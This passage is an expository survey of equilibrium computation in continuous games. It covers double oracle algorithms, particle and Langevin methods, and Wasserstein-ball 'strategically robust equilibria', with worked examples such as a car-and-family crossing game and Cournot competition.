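| 4 | 0 (47%), 0.375 (53%) | −1 (22.5%), 1 (77.5%) | 0.07 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1875 (93%), 0.375 (7%) | −1 (18.75%), 1 (81.25%) | 0.018 | 0 |

With ε = 0.05 the algorithm stops in round 5. If it continues, it keeps halving an interval around 0.2. Ann mixes the two available actions on either side of 0.2 so that they average 0.2, and her best response is always their midpoint. Her possible gain falls to a quarter of its previous value each round.

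Ann never plays exactly 0.2, because every midpoint is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. The total variation distance between her strategy and the equilibrium strategy is therefore 1 in every round, however close her actions come to 0.2. The Wasserstein distance W_1 is 0.19 in round 4 and 0.02 in round 5. It goes to zero because it never exceeds the width of the interval.

### From zero-sum games to all continuous games

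McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in 2003 for finite zero-sum games. Adam and colleagues extended it to zero-sum games with a continuum of actions, and Kroupa and Votroubek extended it further to general-sum games with any number of players.

In a zero-sum game, each subgame can be solved by linear programming. If the game is not zero-sum, even an approximate equilibrium of a finite game can be very hard to find, so Kroupa and Votroubek use other solvers, such as one for linear complementarity problems.

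The stopping rule also had to change. Adam and colleagues compare the most that Ann could get against Ben's current strategy with the least that her current strategy could earn. The value of the game, which is what Ann earns in equilibrium, always lies between these two numbers. In round 5 they are −0.467 and −0.484, and the value is −0.48. Their difference is the sum of what the two players could each gain by changing strategy. A game that is not zero-sum has no single value to bound in this way, so the new rule checks each player's gain separately.

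The gap between the two numbers may not shrink in every round. In the table, the players' combined gain rises from 1 to 1.61 over the first three rounds and then falls to 0.07.

### Why the algorithm works

Kroupa and Votroubek prove that if ε is positive, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds at an ε-equilibrium. If ε is zero, it may run forever, and then every accumulation point of the subgame equilibria is an equilibrium of the full game. An accumulation point is a profile that some subsequence approaches in Wasserstein distance, and at least one exists because the space of mixed strategies is compact.

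If the algorithm stops, the result is an ε-equilibrium, because no action gains more than a best response does. Suppose instead that it never stops, and take a subsequence of the subgame equilibria that converges to a profile σ. We need to show that no player can improve on σ with any action x.

Suppose first that the algorithm adds x to the player's set in some round. In every later round, the player earns at least as much from the subgame equilibrium as from x. Expected payoffs are continuous, so in the limit the player earns at least as much from σ as from x, and therefore at least as much as from any limit of added actions.

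Now suppose the algorithm never adds x. In each round, the player's best response earns at least as much as x. The best responses lie in a compact set, so along a further subsequence they converge to some action x′. This x′ is a limit of added actions, so σ earns at least as much as x′, which earns at least as much as x. Therefore σ is an equilibrium.

The same limits prove the first part of the theorem. Along the subsequence, the payoff of the best response converges to the payoff of x′ against σ, which is at most the payoff of σ. The payoff of the subgame equilibrium converges to the payoff of σ. The gain from a best response is never negative, so it must converge to zero and fall below ε at some round.

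The proof doesn't bound the number of rounds, and Adam and colleagues leave the speed of convergence as an open problem. Ann's quick progress depends on her payoff having a single peak against each of Ben's strategies. In a game whose only equilibrium has infinite support, the algorithm has to add more and more actions as ε shrinks.

### Experiments

Kroupa and Votroubek ran their experiments on an ordinary laptop. One of their games has two players who choose x and y from −1 to 1, with payoffs

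u_1 = −3x²y² − 2x³ + 3y³ + 2xy − x and u_2 = 2x²y² + x²y − 4y³ − x² + 4y.

The algorithm took at most 0.2 seconds to find an equilibrium in which player 1 plays 0.11 with probability 44.19% and −1 with probability 55.81%, while player 2 always plays 0.72. The payoffs are 1.13 and 1.81. Player 1 mixes because, against 0.72, the payoff u_1 has two peaks of nearly equal height, one near 0.11 and one at the endpoint −1.

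They also tested polymatrix games, in which each player in a network plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same action in all of them. On 100 random zero-sum polymatrix games with 20 actions per player, the algorithm took 17.69 iterations and 0.29 seconds on average to reach a 0.01-equilibrium. Each iteration adds at most one action per player, so the final subgames may have contained most of the 20 actions. The test is therefore better evidence that the method is reliable on these games than that it saves work.

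The results are more impressive with a continuum of actions. In 100 random network games with five players, polynomial payoffs of degree up to four and actions from −1 to 1, the algorithm reached the same accuracy in an average of 5.06 iterations and 0.78 seconds. Each iteration took about ten times as long as in the finite games because the oracle had to find the global maximum of a polynomial. Kroupa and Votroubek attribute the algorithm's speed in a related test to the small number of actions used in the equilibria.

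The output still needs interpretation. In a three-player network game, the algorithm had player 2 playing 0.35 with probability 70.8% and 0.36 with probability 29.2%. Player 2's payoff in this game is strictly concave in their own action, so only one action can be a best response. As in Ann's case, the two actions lie on either side of a single one, and this strategy is within 0.01 of a pure strategy in W_1.

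Adam and colleagues found that the double oracle algorithm converged much faster than fictitious play on two games with actions from an interval. They also used it to solve a version of Colonel Blotto in which an army's result on a battlefield rises gradually with its advantage, up to a full win at an advantage of c. With three equal battlefields and c = 1/32, starting from the three allocations that put the whole army on one battlefield was much faster than starting from a random allocation, because the best responses in the first case stay on a grid with spacing c. When the algorithm started with the whole grid, the equilibrium of the first subgame was also an equilibrium of the full game.

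### Have the strategies settled?

Kroupa and Votroubek also track the Wasserstein distance between the strategies of successive rounds. They compute it exactly with a linear program or approximate it from the total variation distance. In their experiments the Wasserstein distance fell quickly towards zero, though it did not fall in every round.

If the strategies converge, the Wasserstein distance between successive strategies must go to zero, but the converse is false. For example, suppose a seller raises the price from 0 by 1, then by 1/2, then by 1/3 and so on, turning back whenever the price reaches 10 or 0. The steps shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the price never settles. It first reaches 10 after 12,367 steps, and by then each step is less than 0.0001.

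The strategies of the oracle algorithm can also fail to converge. Adam and colleagues construct an example by duplicating one player's actions. In our game, let Ann choose x from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3, where x + 2 has the same payoffs as x. The duplicate of a best response is then also a best response, and the oracle may return either. If it returns the original in odd rounds and the duplicate in even rounds, then from round 5 on the probability that Ann plays a duplicate cycles through 93%, 87%, 100% and 47%. Her strategies never converge, although every accumulation point is a mixture of 0.2 and 2.2 and therefore an equilibrium strategy.

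In this example the distance between successive strategies does not go to zero, so the check detects the problem. Merging duplicate actions, as the intrinsic metric does, would solve it. Merging does not help when the algorithm moves between equilibria that differ by more than duplicate actions. Kroupa and Votroubek never saw their sequences fail to converge in the games they tried.

The gain in step 3 is the safer test of quality because it certifies an ε-equilibrium whether or not the strategies converge. The distance indicates whether further rounds are still changing the players' behaviour.

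### What the oracle has to do

The certificate is valid only if the oracle finds a global best response. In the polynomial game above, neither player can gain by a small change from x = 0.065 and y = 0.58, so an oracle that searches only nearby strategies would wrongly indicate an equilibrium. The player who chooses x could gain about 0.83 by switching to −1. Kroupa and Votroubek use global methods for polynomials and local solvers for some other games. The local solvers worked well in their tests but are not guaranteed to find a global best response.

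If an oracle's responses earn at most η less than the best response and no player gains more than ε by switching to them, the profile is an (ε + η)-equilibrium. Li, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?*, use approximate responses in games such as patrolling, where a defender picks a route and an attacker picks a probability of attack for each target. Finding the best route is computationally hard, so they train a neural network to find good ones. With exact best responses, the theorem of Adam and colleagues already applies to these games, because finite action sets also fit the definition of a continuous game. Li, Wang and Chen treat the games as outside the existing theory because the set of routes is discrete.

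The theorem does not cover discontinuous payoffs, because each limit in the proof relies on continuity. It therefore excludes the standard Colonel Blotto game, in which the larger army wins a battlefield however small its advantage. This is why Adam and colleagues smoothed the payoffs.

### Moving a cloud of actions

When actions have many dimensions, finding a global best response can be as hard as solving the game. Particle methods need only the slope of the payoff at the current actions. Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, represent each mixed strategy as a cloud of n actions, called particles. In the simplest version, all particles have weight 1/n, and each one moves in the direction that improves its expected payoff against the opponent's cloud. For Ann and Ben this means

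dx_i/dt = (1/n) Σ_j ∂u/∂x(x_i, y_j) and dy_j/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i ∂u/∂y(x_i, y_j).

This motion is a Wasserstein gradient flow, meaning that it improves a strategy as steeply as possible when W_2 measures the length of each step. Suppose Ann's particles move with velocities v_i for a short time h. The optimal transport plan from the old cloud to the new one sends each particle to its own new position, so the W_2 distance between the clouds is h times the square root of the average v_i². Ann's expected payoff rises at a rate equal to the average of v_i g_i, where g_i is the slope of her payoff at x_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this rate is highest for a given W_2 speed when the velocities are proportional to the slopes.

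For a strategy with a density μ, the flow satisfies

∂μ/∂t = −∇·(μ ∇V),

where V(x) is the expected payoff of x against the opponent's current strategy. The equation states that probability moves uphill on V without appearing or disappearing. In a game, V itself changes as the opponent's cloud moves.

The simple version can get stuck. Suppose all of Ann's particles are at 0.75 and all of Ben's are at 1. Ann is at her best response. Ben would gain 5.5 by jumping to −1, but his particles stay at 1 because his payoff falls if he moves slightly below it. His payoff falls by only 0.01 between 1 and 0.917, then rises all the way to −1.

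### Changing weights as well as positions

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues escape such traps by also changing the particles' weights. The weight w_i of a particle grows at the rate

dw_i/dt = α w_i (payoff of particle i − average payoff of the cloud),

and a second constant, γ, sets how fast the particles move. The motion is then a gradient flow for the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao metric, which charges both for moving probability and for creating it in one place while removing it in another. If Ben also has a particle at −1 with a weight of only 0.001, then for α = 1 that weight grows to one half in about 1.3 units of time, provided that the positions do not change. Probability thereby reaches −1 without crossing the dip.

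A particle with weight zero stays at zero, so the cloud must have particles near the good actions from the start. The convergence theorem of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore assumes that the starting strategies spread probability over the whole action set. With a finite cloud, the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

The theorem states that for any ε, the players' time-averaged strategies form an ε-equilibrium at time t = 1/√(αγ) if γ/α is small enough. The error is measured by the players' combined gain from deviating, so the theorem does not show whether the strategies converge. The proof treats the movement of the particles as a small disturbance, but in practice more movement gave better results, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues could not explain.

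The tests used random polynomial games whose actions are points on a sphere, and averaged 20 runs of 30,000 steps. Changing both the weights and the positions of the particles gave the lowest error throughout, though with few dimensions changing only the weights worked as well. As the number of dimensions grew, the error of the weights-only method rose sharply, while the methods that move particles kept working well. The errors are lower bounds, because the players' gains were estimated by searching for best responses, and the search may have missed them.

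### Adding noise

The other remedy, known as Langevin dynamics, is to give every particle small random kicks as it moves. In the equations of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, this noise has strength 1/β. It would eventually carry Ben's particles across the shallow dip to −1.

Noise also changes where the particles end up. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that if the strategies converge, Ann's limit has a density proportional to e^(βV(x)), where V is her expected payoff against Ben's limit, and Ben's has the same form. There is exactly one such pair, and it is an ε-equilibrium if β is at least of the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε). Economists call it a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some probability. So this method can't reach an equilibrium that uses only a few actions, and with little noise it can take exponentially long to cross a deep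 dip in payoff.

Their theorem leaves open whether the strategies converge. It describes infinitely many particles, but they also show that, over any fixed period of time, the expected squared W_2 distance between the strategy formed by n particles and the infinite-particle strategy goes to zero as n grows. Nilsson and Nyquist (2022), in *A Note on Large Deviations for Interacting Particle Dynamics*, strengthen this with a large deviation principle, under which the probability of a given departure from the limiting path falls exponentially with n.

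### When do noisy particles converge?

A simple game shows why convergence is hard to prove. Ann chooses x to minimise xy, and Ben chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is (0, 0), but if each player continuously follows the slope of xy in their own variable, the pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the pair spirals outwards and after 100 steps is 64% farther from the equilibrium than at the start.

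*On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (Cai, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) shows that the infinite-particle strategies approach the quantal response equilibrium exponentially fast in W_2 if the payoff is strongly convex in the minimiser's action and strongly concave in the maximiser's. Using a finite number of particles N adds an error of order 1/N in Kullback–Leibler divergence for a randomly chosen particle, and a finite step size adds an error proportional to the step size.

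These games have a pure equilibrium, and only the noise makes the limit random. For example, the payoff x²/2 − y²/2 has its equilibrium at (0, 0), but with noise of strength τ each player's strategy converges to a normal distribution with variance τ. Its W_2 distance from "always 0" is √τ, so noise of strength 0.01 gives an error of 0.1.

Without such curvature, an algorithm can move one player much faster than the other. In Ma and Ying's *Provably convergent quasistatic dynamics for mean-field two-player zero-sum games* (2022), one player's particles settle almost completely before the other's take each step. This flow converges to the unique equilibrium of the game with noise, and in experiments it did better than moving both players at once when the noise was small. According to *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropic mean-field min-max games* (2024), Lu proved in 2023 that a finite difference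 in speed is enough for exponential convergence.

Wang and Chizat then asked whether the players' strategies also converge when both move at the same speed and the payoff has no special curvature. In general they do not. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien found a counterexample, and *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026) deals with strategies that keep oscillating. But Seo, Shin and Monmarché (2026) prove in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* that strategies converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast if they start close enough to it in Wasserstein distance. Finite systems of particles are stable in the same way.

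A method without noise can reach the exact equilibrium. Wang and Chizat (2022) update both the weights and the positions of particles in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*. They use proximal steps, which follow the slope at the point where a step ends rather than where it begins. In the game with payoff xy, such steps spiral inwards. If the game meets certain non-degeneracy conditions, their method converges exponentially from any start close enough to the equilibrium.

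*Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) replaces the particles with a small number of normal distributions, whose means, spreads and weights a neural network learns. To prevent cycling, the method penalises strategies for moving away from a reference strategy, which it updates from time to time. It also works in games with many moves, where earlier particle methods are hard to apply. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it played as well as Slumbot, a strong poker program. The method can only approximate equilibria that are close to a mixture of a few normal distributions. In one test game whose equilibrium has infinite support, a neural version of the double oracle algorithm came closer to the equilibrium because it kept adding strategies to its mixture.

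### One particle per player

In a game with many similar players, the particles can stand for the players themselves. In *Particle System Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Large Games*, Tangpi and Touzi (2025) study games in which a player's cost F(x, m) depends on their own action x and on the distribution m of everyone's actions. Each particle moves down the slope of its own cost, with noise of strength σ. The system is meant to approximate the equilibrium for infinitely many players, a distribution m in which every action played minimises F(x, m).

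Their main condition requires a constant ℓ > 0 that works for any two distributions m and m′ and any coupling of them. If (x, x′) is a pair drawn from the coupling, the average of (x − x′) times the difference between the slopes of F at (x, m) and at (x′, m′) must be at least ℓ times the average of |x − x′|². Two populations that follow their slopes downhill then move closer together, even if the players affect one another strongly. Earlier results mostly required the interaction to be weak.

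Under this condition and some smoothness, the squared W_2 distance between a particle's distribution after time t and the equilibrium is at most a constant times

1/N + e^(−ℓt) + σ/ℓ,

where N is the number of particles. Tangpi and Touzi state the bound for the distance itself, but that cannot be right for small σ. With the cost x²/2, the particles settle into a normal distribution with variance σ, at distance √σ from the equilibrium "always 0", and √σ exceeds any fixed multiple of σ once σ is small enough. The squared distance is what their coupling argument bounds.

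They also show that the equilibrium actions of N players approach the infinite-player equilibrium at least as fast as the rate Fournier and Guillin proved for random samples. All these bounds require the cost to be convex in a player's own action, so players have no need to randomise. Tangpi and Touzi leave open how far the method extends to games in which players do need to randomise.

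## Equilibria that hold against nearby strategies

A Nash equilibrium strategy is a best response to what the others play in equilibrium, and it may do badly if they play something slightly different. Suppose the rival in the grain market expects the seller to play A, but wants the price with the best worst-case payoff against all strategies within Wasserstein distance 0.5 of A. The seller's strategy affects the rival's payoff only through the seller's average price, which is 6.5 under A. A strategy within 0.5 of A can lower this average to 6 at most, and the rival's best price is 8 against an average of 6, compared with 8.25 against 6.5. If the seller does play A, charging 8 instead of 8.25 lowers the rival's payoff by about 0.06.

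Lanzetti and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on this idea. A profile is a *strategically robust equilibrium* with radius ε if each player i's strategy μ_i maximises

min U_i(μ_i, σ), over all σ with W_s(σ, μ_−i) ≤ ε.

Here μ_−i is the joint distribution of the other players' actions in equilibrium, and the strategies σ form a Wasserstein ball around it. In this section ε is the radius of the ball, not the gain from deviating as in an ε-equilibrium. Because the ball is centred on equilibrium play, if one player becomes more cautious, the others' balls move.

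When ε = 0, the ball contains only its centre, and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. When ε is at least the diameter of the others' action space, the ball contains every strategy they could play. Each player then plays a maximin, or security, strategy, which maximises their worst possible payoff.

In the grain market, each merchant prepares for an average price ε below the other's equilibrium price y, so the best price is (10 + y − ε)/2. In equilibrium both charge the same price, which is therefore 10 − ε. This price falls to 5 at ε = 5 and stays there for larger radii, because 5 is the best reply to a competitor who gives grain away.

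When the radius ε is small, robust equilibria are close to Nash equilibria. Suppose moving the others' actions by a total distance d changes a player's payoff by at most L·d. In a robust equilibrium, a player's actual payoff is at least the worst payoff of the chosen strategy over the ball, which is at least the worst payoff of any alternative. That in turn is at least the alternative's actual payoff minus Lε. So no player can gain more than Lε by deviating, and robust equilibria approach the set of Nash equilibria as ε shrinks.

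### Opponents who deviate together

With three or more players, the ball contains joint distributions of the others' actions, including correlated ones. Suppose a baker buys from two mills and must close on days when neither delivers. Each mill independently fails to deliver on 10% of days, so the baker closes on 1% of days. Let the distance between two outcomes be the number of mills that behave differently.

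On 18% of days exactly one mill fails. A ball of radius 0.18 contains the joint strategy in which the other mill fails on those days too, so the bakery closes on 19% of days. If the mills could deviate only independently, the worst they could do with the same total distance is each fail on 19% of days, which would close the bakery on 3.6% of days.

Lanzetti and colleagues allow correlated deviations partly because this makes the worst case easier to find. Expected payoff is linear in a joint distribution and the ball is convex, so the problem is convex. With independent deviations, the payoff depends on a product of several unknown strategies, which is much harder to minimise. However, allowing correlation can be somewhat pessimistic. Correlated failures are a real danger if one flood can stop both mills, but not if the mills have nothing in common.

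### Why a Wasserstein ball

Lanzetti and colleagues want a set of strategies that includes actions the other players never play in equilibrium, can grow from a single point to the whole space, and keeps the computation manageable. A Kullback–Leibler ball does not meet the first requirement. Suppose a driver expects a family to wait at the kerb. Any strategy that sometimes crosses has infinite divergence from "always wait", so a ball of any finite radius contains only "always wait", and the driver does not prepare for the family to cross.

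Swapping the two arguments of the divergence allows new actions, but the divergence still doesn't depend on how close actions are. Such a ball around "always 9" excludes "always 8.99" at every finite radius. Sets that fix only some averages fail the second test. For example, the set of strategies with an average price of 6.5 includes both A and "always 6.5", so it never shrinks to A alone.

### The car and the family

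The main example in the paper is a car approaching a family at the roadside. Lanzetti and colleagues use these payoffs, with the car's first:

| | family waits | family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| car maintains speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| car decelerates | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| car stops | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the car maintains its speed and the family waits. In another, the car stops and the family crosses. In the third, the car decelerates with probability 0.55 and stops otherwise, while the family crosses with probability 9/14. If both sides play security strategies, the car stops and the family waits. The car decelerating while the family waits is not a Nash equilibrium, because the car could raise its payoff by 1 by maintaining its speed.

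The paper uses the 0-or-1 ground metric, so the Wasserstein distance is total variation and the radius is the probability that the other side does something else. If the family is supposed to wait, the worst case is that it crosses with probability ε. Maintaining speed then gives the car 10 − 60ε, decelerating gives 9 − 14ε, and stopping gives 0. Maintaining speed is best up to ε = 1/46 (about 0.022), decelerating is best from there to 9/14 (about 0.643), and stopping is best above that.

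The family faces a similar choice when the car is supposed to stop. In the worst case the car maintains its speed with probability ε, so crossing gives 10 − 110ε and waiting gives −1. Crossing is worthwhile only up to ε = 0.1. The mixed equilibrium shifts steadily as ε grows and also disappears at ε = 0.1.

For radii between 0.1 and 0.643, the only robust equilibrium is the sensible one, in which the car decelerates and the family waits. Lanzetti and colleagues numerically estimate the thresholds as about 0.03, 0.11 and 0.65. The small differences are expected from solving the game in steps of 0.01. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would decelerate too, but the paper has no data on drivers, and other payoffs would give other thresholds.

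### Why a robust equilibrium exists

Robust equilibria exist under the same conditions as Nash equilibria, so every continuous game has a robust equilibrium for every radius. The proof follows Glicksberg's but replaces the expected payoff with the worst payoff over the ball. The worst payoff is a minimum of linear functions of a player's own strategy, so it is concave in that strategy and the set of best replies is convex.

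The worst payoff must also be continuous, which is less obvious because the ball moves with its centre. Suppose the centres μ_n converge to μ. Two things need checking:

- If σ_n is in the ball around μ_n and σ_n converges to σ, then σ is in the ball around μ, because the Wasserstein distance is continuous.
- Every σ in the ball around μ is a limit of strategies in the balls around the μ_n. If σ is strictly inside the ball, then by the triangle inequality it is in the ball around μ_n for all large n. If σ is on the edge, mixing in a little of μ brings it strictly inside.

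So the ball neither gains nor loses strategies abruptly, and the worst payoff varies continuously.

Checking deviations to single actions is no longer enough, because a cautious player can gain from randomising. Suppose a player wins 1 for correctly guessing which side of a coin an opponent chose, and the ball contains every strategy the opponent could use. Always guessing the same side guarantees an expected payoff of only 0, but guessing each side with probability ½ guarantees ½.

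### An adversary who pays for distance

To find a player's worst payoff directly, one must search over infinitely many strategies σ. Duality turns this into a search over a single number λ. Let u(b) be the player's expected payoff when the others play b. The worst payoff over the ball equals the maximum, over all λ ≥ 0, of

E[min over b of (u(b) + λ d(a, b)^s)] − λε^s,

where a is drawn from the others' equilibrium play. We can imagine an adversary who sees each action a and may replace it with any b, at a price of λ per unit of d^s. The formula comes from writing σ as the result of a coupling whose average d^s is at most ε^s, and charging λ for any excess over this budget. Once there is a price, the adversary can decide what to do with each action a separately.

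For a car that decelerates while the family is supposed to wait, the formula gives the maximum over λ of min(9, −5 + λ) − λε. The adversary makes the family cross when λ is below 14 but not when it is above 14. The maximum is at λ = 14, which gives 9 − 14ε as before. So for s = 1, the best λ is the rate at which the guaranteed payoff falls as the ball grows.

Lanzetti and colleagues use this formula to show that finding an approximate robust equilibrium of a finite game is in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, so finding an approximate robust equilibrium is no harder, up to polynomial factors. In the proof, each player chooses λ along with a strategy. The player's payoff is concave in both, and Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis had shown in 2023 that finding approximate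 equilibria of such games is in PPAD.

With two players, a robust equilibrium solves a linear complementarity problem, as a Nash equilibrium does, so existing solvers work. The paper claims that this requires no additional computation. The complexity class is the same, but the problem is larger because the conditions include one inequality for every pair (a, b) of the other players' joint actions. In a game of ten players with ten actions each, a player's nine opponents have 10^9 joint actions, which gives 10^18 pairs.

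### Games in which caution raises both payoffs

In some games both players earn more at a robust equilibrium than at a Nash equilibrium, even if nobody deviates. Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification". One of their examples is the inspection game, in which a worker decides whether to shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect:

| | employer inspects | employer does not inspect |
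|---|---|---|
| worker shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| worker works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium both players choose each action with probability ½, and the expected payoffs are 5 for the worker and −2.5 for the employer. If both players instead have a radius ε below ½, again with the 0-or-1 metric, the worker prepares for an inspection probability ε higher than the true one, and the employer does the same for shirking. Each is then indifferent only if the true probability of the other's action is ½ − ε. Inspection and shirking both become less likely, and at ε = ¼ the payoffs are 5.625 for the worker and 0.625 for the employer. When ε exceeds ½, the employer always inspects, the worker always works, and the payoffs are 5 and 0.

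In the free-rider game, two players each receive a public good worth 1 if at least one of them contributes, and each contributor bears a cost of 0.4. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player contributes with probability 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 0.6. Robust players contribute with probability 0.6 + ε, because each prepares for a partner who contributes less often. Their expected payoffs are higher than in the Nash equilibrium for every ε between 0 and 0.4, and peak at 0.64 when ε = 0.2.

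Robustness looks good in comparison with the mixed equilibrium, but the game also has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one player contributes and gets 0.6 while the other doesn't and gets 1. Both remain robust equilibria with the same payoffs up to ε = 0.4, and their total of 1.6 is well above the best robust total of 1.28. Beyond 0.4, caution leads both players to always contribute and get 0.6 each, although one contribution would be enough to provide the good.

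### Does robustness raise payoffs in general?

Another of the paper's examples is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities. It is a concave game, meaning that action sets are convex and compact and each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own action. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that such games have a pure robust equilibrium for every radius, even though the ball contains mixed deviations.

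Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 4 and earns 16. A robust firm prepares for its competitor to produce ε more, which has the same effect as a production cost of ε per unit, so each firm produces 4 − ε/3. At ε = 3 each produces 3 and earns 18, the most they could earn by colluding. At ε = 6 each earns 16 again, and beyond that they earn less than in the Nash equilibrium. Buyers lose, since the price at ε = 3 is 6 instead of 4.

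In the grain market, caution has the opposite effect. At the robust equilibrium both merchants charge 10 − ε and earn 100 − 10ε, so each earns 90 at ε = 1 instead of 100. Their guaranteed earnings fall too. A merchant who charges 10 against a competitor within 1 of 10 earns at least 90, but at the robust equilibrium each merchant charges 9 and prepares for a competitor at 8, which guarantees only 81. Each merchant's caution lowers the price that the other has to prepare for, which makes the other more cautious.

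The difference between the two markets comes from how each player's caution affects the others. Near a pure Nash equilibrium in the interior of the action sets, a small change in a player's own action barely affects that player's payoff, because the action was already optimal. A small change in the other player's action has a much larger effect. A cautious Cournot firm produces less, which helps its competitor, while a cautious merchant cuts its price, which hurts its competitor.

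Coordination games also show that robustness doesn't always raise payoffs. In a stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts it alone gets 0, and hunting hares always pays 2. With the 0-or-1 metric, hunting the stag guarantees 4(1 − ε), so above ε = ½ both players hunt hares and earn 2 each instead of 4. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents on a 9-by-9 grid version of this game, using a risk-aversion parameter instead of a Wasserstein ball. The more risk-averse agents settled on hares, and the others on stags. When the partner's play was noisy, the hare hunters kept most of their payoff and the stag hunters lost much of theirs.

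*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves a similar result for large populations. In its example, two players get 4 each if both choose the first action and 3 each if both choose the second. If they differ, the one who chose the first gets 0 and the other gets 2. Sufficiently risk-averse populations settle on the second action, and sufficiently risk-seeking ones on the first. Wasserstein balls also rank the second action as safer, since the equilibrium on the first disappears at ε = 0.4 and the equilibrium on the second at ε = 0.6. Beyond that, both players use a cautious mixture that gives each of them 2.4.

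### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, every saddle point is a robust equilibrium at every radius. Let (p, q) be a saddle point with value v. The first player gets at least v from p whatever the second does, and exactly v against q, so the worst payoff of p over any ball around q is v. Any other strategy gets at most v against q, so its worst payoff over the ball is at most v. The same argument applies to the second player.

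The converse also holds. At a robust equilibrium (p, q), the minimax theorem on the ball around q shows that the first player can guarantee at least v there, so p earns at least v against every strategy in the ball, including q. By the same reasoning for the second player, p earns at most v against q, and therefore exactly v. If p earned less than v against some strategy of the second player, it would also earn less than v against q with a little of that strategy mixed in, and this mixture would lie in the ball. So p guarantees at least v against every strategy, and q likewise holds the first player to at most v. Lanzetti and colleagues state the result for finite games, but this argument also works for continuous ones.

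### Choosing the radius and the metric

The modeller chooses ε and the ground metric. With the 0-or-1 metric and s = 1, the radius is the largest probability of crossing that the driver thinks is worth preparing for. With s = 2, a radius of ε allows a probability of only ε², and the thresholds in the car game become 0.15, 0.32 and 0.80. With any metric, a ball of a given radius gets smaller as s grows, so a player who fears rare disasters needs a larger radius when s is larger.

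The choice of metric can also change the thresholds. Suppose decelerating is at distance 1 from both maintaining speed and stopping, which are 2 apart. The family would then still cross in front of a stopping car for ε up to 0.2 instead of 0.1. A given radius also provides less protection per opponent in larger games. If the distance between joint actions is the sum of the players' distances, nine opponents who each deviate by 0.1 together deviate by 0.9.

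The radius is easier to interpret with the intrinsic metric, which compares actions by their effect on payoffs, because no strategy in a ball of radius ε can lower a player's payoff by more than ε below its equilibrium level. One could also estimate ε from how far past play in similar games was from equilibrium, but a small sample would make this distance look too large, and the radius itself influences how people play.

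### Later work

In *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) put the ball around the population's aggregate behaviour instead of its joint actions, so the computation does not grow with the number of players. They apply this to 100 electric cars charging overnight. Robust drivers avoid the hours when many others charge, because a small rise in demand would cost them most then. In one version, the price is fixed in the evening and rises with demand in the early morning, and a radius of 1.2 brings the total cost down to the lowest possible. Larger radii make drivers spread their charging almost evenly, whatever the other demand for electricity. They leave open exactly when robustness lowers everyone's costs.

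Other work fixes the adversary's penalty λ instead of the radius. In *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026) let two players steer a number from 1 towards 0 in three steps, where each player's cost depends on their own effort and the final distance from 0. Each robust player fears that the other will do too little and so does more, which slightly lowers the total cost. When a partner's actions contain a random error, robustness lowers the 95th percentile of a player's cost from 10.80 to 8.12 but raises the 5th percentile from 0.04 to 0.32.

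Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, allow a separate penalty for each opponent, so a player can trust some more than others. They also test four firms that build up capacity over ten periods and then compete as in Cournot's model. When the adversary's penalty is 5, 3, 2 and 1, each firm's return is 46.31, 50.55, 52.97 and 48.48 respectively, so returns are again highest with moderate caution.

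Lanzetti and colleagues conjectured that robustness might make equilibria easier to compute. Velasevic and colleagues prove a result of this kind for games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and no final period. Under standard conditions, if players are robust enough, there is exactly one equilibrium in linear policies within a bounded region, and players reach it by repeatedly choosing best responses.

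## Small mistakes and small mutations in games with infinitely many actions

Two sellers intend to charge 9 every day. On 1% of days, the first forgets and charges a random price between 0 and 10. The second has a faulty till that always charges 8.99.

So a small deviation can mean a small probability of playing any action, or a slight shift that happens every time. Under W_1, both sellers are close to charging 9, but under total variation only the forgetful one is. The choice of distance matters for perfect equilibrium, which concerns players' small mistakes, and for evolutionary stability, which concerns small mutations in a population.

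### Selten's trembling hand

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and each gets 1 if both choose right and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone. But it is a poor prediction, because choosing right never lowers a player's payoff and raises it whenever the other player chooses right by mistake.

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed to exclude such equilibria by supposing that players sometimes choose actions by mistake. An equilibrium of a finite game is *perfect* if it is the limit of a sequence of strategy profiles in which every player gives every action positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to every profile in the sequence. In the example, the only perfect equilibrium is the one in which both players choose right.

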